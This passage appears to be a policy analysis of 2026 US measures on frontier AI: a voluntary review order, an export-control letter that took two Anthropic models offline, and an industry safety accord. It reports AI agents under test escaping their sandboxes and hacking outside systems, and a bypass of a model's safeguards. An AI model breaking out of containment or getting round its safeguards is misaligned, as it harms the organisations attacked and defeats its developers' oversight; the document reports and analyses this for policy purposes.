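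In one of Conner's hypothetical worst cases, the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but without published criteria, nobody could identify a rule it would break. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Conner and the order's defenders therefore disagree mostly about who should check the president.

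### The case for the order

Speed is the defenders' best argument. Trump signed the order 56 days after the Mythos announcement, about a quarter of the time Biden's order took after GPT-4. Liu calls the new order a textbook example of soft law, fast and flexible. BGR calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point, even for people who dislike the 30 days. The order is also flexible, because the NSA can move its threshold as models improve without the months of public comment a regulation needs. But this means a developer's model may become covered without warning.

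A week before the signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that a government frightened by AI would seek access to models with or without an order, and that without one it would rely on back-channel deals with no stable rules. The order should have prevented such deals, yet the GPT-5.6 request came 24 days after Trump signed the order and looks very like the arrangement they had warned about. The August framework may since have put such requests on a regular footing, but only people who have read it know whether it has.

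They were more convincing about the risk of having no process. They predicted that if a dangerous model arrived before one was in place, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach.

### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), also by Liu, starts from the problem that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, because they already have secure facilities and defense contracts and don't depend on AI companies for money. Agencies would still make the final decision.

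An extra assessor should catch technical errors. It would do less about political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors and the centers rely on government funding. It would also take up part of a 30-day window that is already short, though Liu considers the loss of time manageable.

Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, such as running a power grid. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no secrets. It would also rule out Conner's election example, since a political party does not operate critical infrastructure.

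Neither proposal would tell a developer in advance whether its model is likely to need a review. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a simple screen based on computing power or capability, and updating it over time. The computing threshold in Biden's order was a crude screen of this kind. A similar one would at least let a small company left out of the August preview work out whether to call the government before releasing a model.

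## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models without a license. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the license requirement 18 days later.

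The two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying system. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

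| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells White House officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sends the letter; Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Four House members from both parties send Lutnick twelve questions |
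| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

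Accounts of 12 June conflict. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats one official's remark to Politico that the export controls were "a last resort". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official complained of Anthropic's "recklessness", while a source close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything. Nobody disputes that Anthropic left the models running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

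The government asked Anthropic for nearly the same thing twice that day, which made the day close to an experiment on voluntary requests. Anthropic declined the voluntary request, then complied in under five hours after a letter threatened criminal penalties.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

According to Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the letter named one danger, that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. The letter did not explain why officials thought this might happen.

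Officials gave reporters several other reasons. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that Amazon's finding made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take weeks. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this suspicion with the company.

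Each of these reasons calls for a different remedy. A better filter closes a gap in Fable 5's safeguards but does nothing about a Mythos customer with ties to China. The strength of the government's own networks does not depend on Anthropic. In a published order, the government would have had to tell the company which problem to solve.

Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that Amazon's method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. If one narrow gap justified a recall, it said, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

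In the company's later tests, eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, reproduced the most serious example in Amazon's report, so denying Fable 5 to Chinese intelligence on that ground would have achieved little. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

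The government has a better argument about the risk in general. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts controls on what a model adds to existing tools with controls on any sensitive capability it has. The first approach favors Anthropic, but there is a serious case for the second because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for the public, and only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities in Fable 5. After a minor bypass was found within two days, officials could reasonably worry about the next one. But nobody had found a method that unlocked Fable 5's hacking skills broadly, and Anthropic had offered to keep monitoring for one.

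Anthropic did not object to a government being able to stop a release, but it wanted Congress to create that power, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by outside experts for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei had also asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In the letter, the government used the kind of power Amodei had proposed, but without the outside testing or the protections.

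### How an "is informed" letter works

The Export Administration Regulations, which led to the shutdown, govern what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

1. The regulations list goods, software and technology that need a license for export. Neither model was on the list. The Biden administration had added model weights in January 2025, but Trump's BIS dropped that rule in May 2025.
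2. Some exports need a license even if the item is not on the list. Under section 744.22, published by BIS, an exporter needs one if it knows that a military intelligence agency in China, Russia or one of several other countries will use the item.
3. The same section lets BIS tell one company, by "specific notice", that it needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" of such use. This notice is the "is informed" letter, and the duty applies as soon as the company receives it.
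4. The company can apply for a license, but under section 744.22 BIS starts from a presumption that it will refuse.
5. The company risks criminal and civil penalties if it carries on without one.

The order also applied inside the United States, because a further rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, but many of Anthropic's researchers were not exempt.

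BIS has usually sent these letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that they are confidential and often precede a public rule. Secrecy makes sense for chips because a public proposal would give the buyer time to complete the purchase. The 2018 Act also exempts export controls from most of the law that requires agencies to consult the public and lets people challenge their decisions in court. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the review by other departments that license applications receive, according to S&P Global (2026).

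Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including people from allied countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for such broad coverage.

Lutnick also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which the department had never used before, according to an expert whom Freifeld and Shepardson cite. The statute, section 4817 of Title 50, expressly allows Commerce to impose such a control by informing a person that a license is required. But it covers only technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had done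 this. Kessler's testimony suggests it had not, although Kessler was describing the letter, not any earlier decision about the technology.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The hardest legal question is what Anthropic was exporting. Fable 5's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. A user in Paris sends a question and gets text back without seeing the weights or the code.

BIS had long treated this kind of service as outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that say remote use of cloud software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

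Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. The regulations let a foreign national in the United States receive a compiled program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like its source code. The government's likeliest argument for controlling access to a model relies on a similar risk, that a foreign laboratory can copy much of the model's ability by training its own model on the answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and others do this. But if the risk of copying does not make sharing compiled software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

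Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a stronger theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore itself count as an export. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and did not name any controlled item that they helped to make.

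Section 4817 creates another difficulty for Commerce because it cannot be used to control anything that an older trade law protects as "informational materials", a category meant for things such as books and films. A customer has argued in a lawsuit that this protection covers Fable 5. The argument is untested, though a plain-text answer looks more like a book than a shipment of chips.

The government's case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that barring these employees could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

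The customer, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada who used Fable 5. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court little to decide. Anthropic chose to negotiate. It had just filed for a stock market listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

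### What changed before the models came back

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the concern is who uses a model, because Anthropic knew each Mythos customer, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought some earlier Mythos partners, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, were too close to China.

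For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the request to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it weakens the case for the order. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models. Commerce has not published any assessment made before 12 June.

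Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the original problem. According to DW, Lutnick listed three conditions that Anthropic had accepted:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for these and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic's own list is more specific. The company offered officials early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a shared scale for rating bypasses. The scale would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score very low for what it added.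 If both sides had accepted such a scale, it might have quickly settled the argument on 12 June.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", and kept the right to impose them again. The public never saw a list of conditions with a deadline, although it had seen one when Italy suspended its order against ChatGPT.

### What the order cost

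Anthropic complied fully, as anyone could confirm by trying to open the models. It went further than the order required and cut off American citizens too, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality on the spot. Any company that sells a chatbot to the public would probably have had the same problem. Commerce had applied a control written for shipments to a known buyer to a service with millions of anonymous users, and the result was a recall.

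The immediate damage was limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* still advised companies to search their systems for software that called the two models automatically, sometimes because a tool had switched to the newest model by itself. Security teams, including those in allied countries, could no longer use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems.

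Customers' confidence may have suffered more. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank on international economics, told Axios that buyers would now expect the government to cut off future models from OpenAI and Google as well (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). The administration was then running a program to promote American AI abroad. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, said the order showed that the program's strategy no longer mattered to the people making decisions (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

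In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, writes that buyers who lose access to American products turn to worse ones, which other countries then improve. Reinsch has seen this happen with satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment, but also thinks loose controls are dangerous and offers no easy solution. Nobody has yet measured how many customers left American AI companies after June, so this harm is a forecast.

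### Was it retaliation?

In February 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court when the export letter arrived, so many people suspected the letter was a second punishment.

Some evidence supports them. The government reportedly did not plan to send similar letters to companies whose models had comparable hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays a report that the White House wanted to send a message. Much of what officials told the press also concerned the company's attitude, which is an odd basis for an export control.

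However, the sequence of events does not fit a planned punishment well. The complaint came from Amazon, which had billions at stake in Anthropic's success. Anthropic had told the government about the release in advance, and officials had let it go ahead. They later asked the company to pull the model before ordering it to. On 19 June Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). A week later officials persuaded OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit its own new model.

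Most likely, the earlier fight had left officials with little trust in Anthropic, and they mistook a technical disagreement for defiance. That would still be a bad reason to recall a product, and because its letter was secret and gave no criteria, the department could not disprove the worse suspicion. As an easy remedy, Just Security suggested that Commerce disclose the threat it saw, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness.

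Some lawmakers wanted rules as well. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had ended by then, but the threat of another letter still gave developers a reason to take part in the voluntary reviews.

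## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, three months after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the White House went back to voluntary promises. The leaders of six American AI companies signed a one-page agreement to check their own models and let outsiders check them too. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

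The accord takes its name from an executive order Trump signed the same day, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The accord therefore covers the frontier models that companies are building now, not only hypothetical machines far more capable than people.

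### Models that got out during testing

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached computer systems outside the company. Developers usually test an AI agent (a model that can use a computer and work through a long task by itself) in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to have no route to real systems. The agent might get a hacking exercise with dummy targets. But someone may set up the sandbox badly, and an agent that is good at finding security holes can find the ones in the sandbox itself. The agent may then carry on with its task against real organizations.

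The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. On 6 August, Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI had described how its agents coordinated during the break-in, and that more hacks by AI agents had emerged. In September, the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

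Existing measures were poorly suited to these incidents. Reviews under Executive Order 14409 take place shortly before a developer shares a model with partners, but these agents did their damage earlier, during testing, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts. California's SB 53 comes closest to covering such incidents, but it lets each company decide how to prevent them.

The accord came two to three months after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, company leaders had also publicly discussed a slowdown, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) connects the White House meeting to those discussions. The accord does not limit the pace of development.

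### The text

The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the account in webindia123, each company that trains and deploys frontier models must set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
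2. An internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve.

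The clause on hacking is clearly a response to the events of the summer. It is more useful than most promises in earlier accords because it applies during training, when neither the public nor a regulator can see the model. The board committee could help in a case like the one the Times described. If executives dismiss a warning from their safety staff, the staff's reports should still reach directors who do not work for those executives.

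However, that depends on how the committee behaves. OpenAI created a board safety committee in 2024, about two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so having such a committee is not enough.

The 2026 accord contains no thresholds and, unlike the Seoul commitments, no promise to stop. A company whose auditor finds a serious failure must fix it but may keep training the model in the meantime. The accord set no dates when the companies signed it, attaches no penalty to a broken promise, and names nobody to enforce it. Trump's signature does not make the accord binding, because a president cannot create a legal duty for a company by signing its promise.

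The accord's wording on future legislation is cautious. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and say they will carry out the steps whether or not a law requires them. Unlike the 2023 commitments, which were to last until regulation arrived, the 2026 promise has no end date. This should make it more durable, but it also means the signatories treat a law as optional.

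### Who signed and who did not

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for it on the day its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at a company conference.

*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that more than a dozen technology chief executives attended the White House meeting, so fewer than half of those present can have signed. Microsoft and Amazon are the most notable non-signatories. Both build their own models and rent computing power to other developers. Both also signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU code of practice, so neither avoids such promises on principle.

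Their absence matters less than it may seem for the risk that prompted the accord, because the three companies that disclosed incidents all signed. xAI's signature is a gain because the company never joined the 2023 commitments. The bigger gap is that no developer from China or Europe signed, and anyone can download the weights of the leading Chinese models.

By December the White House was listing SpaceX in place of xAI, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the promise still covers the same models. But the promised board committee would presumably consist of SpaceX directors, who also oversee the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

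### How the accord got its dates

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump also told the group to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

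The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
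- biosecurity and other uses of AI that can serve both civilian and military ends
- control of models, and who is accountable for them

The task force also told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Reporting incidents to the government was not one of the four layers, so officials were already asking for more than the companies had agreed to, and they had no new legal power to enforce the request.

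On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates. The left two columns of the table follow the White House statement as given by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
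| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor names the other |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Read the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet and check on compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

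These dates are an improvement, because the earlier promise to work with an auditor could have gone unfulfilled for years without anyone being able to call it broken. Now a company without an auditor on 1 January has broken its promise. A fixed date worked for several of the Seoul signatories, but they had promised a public document. Of the five new commitments, only the roadmap has to be public.

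Two of the dates are also easy to meet. Some signatories already had safety teams, and US stock exchanges require listed companies such as Google's parent, Meta and Nvidia to have an independent audit committee, which could add AI to its work. Even so, the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for an auditor to finish or publish an audit. A company could keep its pledge by hiring a firm on 31 December with a contract that runs until 2029.

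Gold and Talcott found that House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but had given no sign of what they would be. One possibility is that the agency of Ferguson, who is on the task force, could bring a deception case against a company that announced an auditor it never hired. Shareholders in a listed company could also sue over such a false statement. Neither kind of case would work against a company that truthfully announced a poor audit.

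### Who counts as independent, and against what standard

The six companies modeled their promise on corporate finance, where internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee all check a company's accounts. Mark Zuckerberg said the purpose of "multiple layers" of auditing was to give the public confidence in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Clayton knows the financial system of checks well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

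Financial audits depend on rules that the accord lacks. Until 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate off after five years, and has independent directors choose the auditor instead of executives. It also created a public board that sets auditing standards and inspects the firms.

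The accord contains the word "independent" but no rules to ensure independence. A company may choose and pay its own auditor, and the reported text does not stop it from buying other services from the same firm. The directors also don't have to be independent in any strict sense. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace any director.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An accounting firm can check whether staff followed a procedure, but it may be unable to tell whether a sandbox would contain a capable agent. A research organization such as METR can test what a model does, but it needs the developer's permission and may never see the company's internal controls. A company can satisfy the text by hiring either one, but a thorough check needs both.

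The head of an audit firm wrote an article in Fortune about the accord's audits. The firm stands to gain if AI companies have to buy more and stricter audits, though that doesn't make the article wrong. The companies have the opposite interest, in quick and undemanding audits, and they choose which audits to buy.

The lack of a standard is probably a worse problem than the question of the auditor's independence. The auditor must assess whether the controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company plans to review the logs of its test agents once a month and does so, an honest auditor would have to pass it, even though an agent could operate outside the company for weeks before anyone noticed. The standards due by 31 January are also internal, so the six companies may end up with six different standards, and nobody could compare the results.

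Companies must also hire the auditor a month before they need any standards for it to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, had described this problem in June, in comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It objected that the blueprint presented its obligations as a list when they formed a sequence with unstated prerequisites, and gave third-party audits as an example. The same objection applies to the accord. An auditor hired early could help a company write its standards, but would then be judging its own work.

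A shared standard could build on the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which at least four of the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) have already agreed to follow. An American auditor could use the chapter now. The obstacle is political, since the US administration is hostile to the code. The government's own testing center could write an American equivalent. The companies' regular meetings might also produce one, though competitors have little reason to set themselves a demanding standard.

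The summer's incidents suggest that a useful audit could include a fake escape, in which a harmless program leaves the sandbox and contacts an outside server while the auditor times how long the company takes to notice. OpenAI's agents occupied a German wiki for two months in the spring. Detection times would be comparable across companies, and publishing them would reveal little to an attacker.

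### The bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, a single senator's objection blocked a Senate bill to make safety reviews mandatory. The bill's supporters had tried to pass it without a vote, which is much quicker than the usual route but requires every senator's consent. They could still try to get time for a debate, but would then normally need 60 of the 100 senators to end it.

The House was at an earlier stage. In June 2026, members had a discussion draft of an AI bill, a version circulated for comment before formal introduction. Another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), dates from February. A 2024 bill of the same name would have written the government's AI Safety Institute into law, so that a president could not close it by order.

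By early December Congress had still passed no law requiring safety reviews of frontier models. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the companies' first deadlines. Any bill that has not passed before the Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one.

The White House had its own plan for a statute. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the plan as a proposal to override state AI laws and promote innovation without new regulatory bodies.

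### Whether the accord delays a law or prepares one

Some of the people who made the accord saw it as an alternative to regulation. Trump told Semafor that there should be "tremendous self-regulation". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the matter as settled.

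Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. House Speaker Johnson, who has great influence over which bills the House votes on, promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but this did not commit Congress to anything. Amodei was already asking for a law before the accord existed.

The timing on 29 September is weak evidence that the accord caused the Senate bill to fail, because one senator can block any bill in this way, with or without an accord. Nor did the accord create the administration's opposition to a new regulator, since its framework for legislation had appeared by 1 July, before the Hugging Face break-in. The accord may well have given reluctant politicians something to cite after an alarming summer, though. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary environmental programs weaken support for regulation most when a whole industry joins. If the same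 is true of AI, the absence of Microsoft and Amazon may slightly help the push for regulation.

There is a better case that the accord helps lawmakers decide what a law should contain. SB 53 grew out of companies' own frameworks in much the same way, though it does not require an audit. If six leading developers have auditors by January, companies can hardly claim that audits are impossible, and lawmakers can ask those auditors what they were allowed to see. The task force's 120 days end twelve days after the last of the agreed dates, so its advice will be a good early test of whether officials mean the accord to prepare a law. If they do, they should by then be able to report which companies met their dates and recommend which of the four layers to make compulsory.

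A federal law could still leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. If Congress copied the four layers into a statute and, as the White House framework proposes, overrode state AI laws in the same bill, developers would have to hire an auditor, who might measure them only against their own intentions. But they could be freed from the California and New York requirements to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and from the fines for violations.

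## Speed, compliance and durability compared

The table lists twelve instruments from shortest to longest adoption lag. The last two have no such lag, because an election and a summit set their dates.

| Instrument | Prompting event | Lag (days) | Legal force | Coverage | Best evidence of compliance | Lifespan | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Amazon's warning, 11 June 2026 | 1 | Binding | Two models, one company | Both models offline in under five hours | 18 days | Anthropic's promises of early access; the power to send another letter |
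| Blocks on Grok | Malaysia's notice to X, 3 January 2026 | 8 (Malaysia) | Binding | One chatbot, three countries | X's assurances; journalists found gaps | 5 to 21 days | The assurances; an EU ban on such tools |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 10 | Binding | One service, one country | Most conditions met within 29 days | 12 days, then suspended | New privacy notices and age checks; a court annulled the fine |
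| FCC ruling on AI voices | Fake Biden call, 21 January 2024 | 18 | Explains a binding law | Almost any caller, phone calls only | A political group sought a waiver | In force in October 2026 | The whole ruling |
| Executive Order 14409 | Mythos announcement, 7 April 2026 | 56 | Binds agencies; optional for developers | Models above a secret hacking threshold | Agencies met their deadline; company participation is secret | In force | Too early |
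| Accord on Super Intelligence | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | 60–90 | None | Six companies | Nothing due before 31 December | No end date | Too early |
| China's Interim Measures | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 225 | Binding | Public chatbots in mainland China | More than 700 services filed | In force since August 2023 | A national standard and a labeling rule |
| White House commitments | ChatGPT | 233 | None | 16 companies | Just over half of 30 indicators | No end date | Subjects of the reporting duty in Order 14110 |
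| Executive Order 14110 | ChatGPT | 334 | Binds agencies; reporting duty for developers | Models above 10^26 operations | White House says agencies met every deadline | 448 days | The testing institute, chief AI officers, some agency rules |
| EU code of practice | ChatGPT | 953 | None of its own; the AI Act binds | 21 full signatories, plus xAI for safety | OpenAI filed an incident report | In force | Too early |
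| 2024 election accord | US vote, 5 November 2024 | 263 before the vote | None | 27 companies | Replies addressed 66 percent of commitments | 319 days | No successor |
| Seoul commitments | Summit, 21 May 2024 | None | None | 20 companies | 12 published frameworks | No end date | Publication duties in California and New York |

Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days, from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. The export-control letter lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June 2026. The Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026, when Robles reported the signing. According to The Jerusalem Post, its first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December, 65 days later. Setting a date for hiring an auditor therefore took longer than the administration took to issue Order 14409 after Mythos.

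### Existing powers made for speed

All four measures that came within three weeks used existing legal powers, so officials only had to decide that an old rule applied to a new product. Making a measure binding did not by itself cause much delay. After ChatGPT's release, China issued its binding Measures eight days before the White House announced its voluntary commitments.

Some of the lags are short only because the count starts late. The FCC had opened its inquiry 66 days before the fake Biden call. The export-control letter took 66 days if the count starts with the announcement of Mythos, when the public first learned what such a model could do.

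### Promises that companies keep

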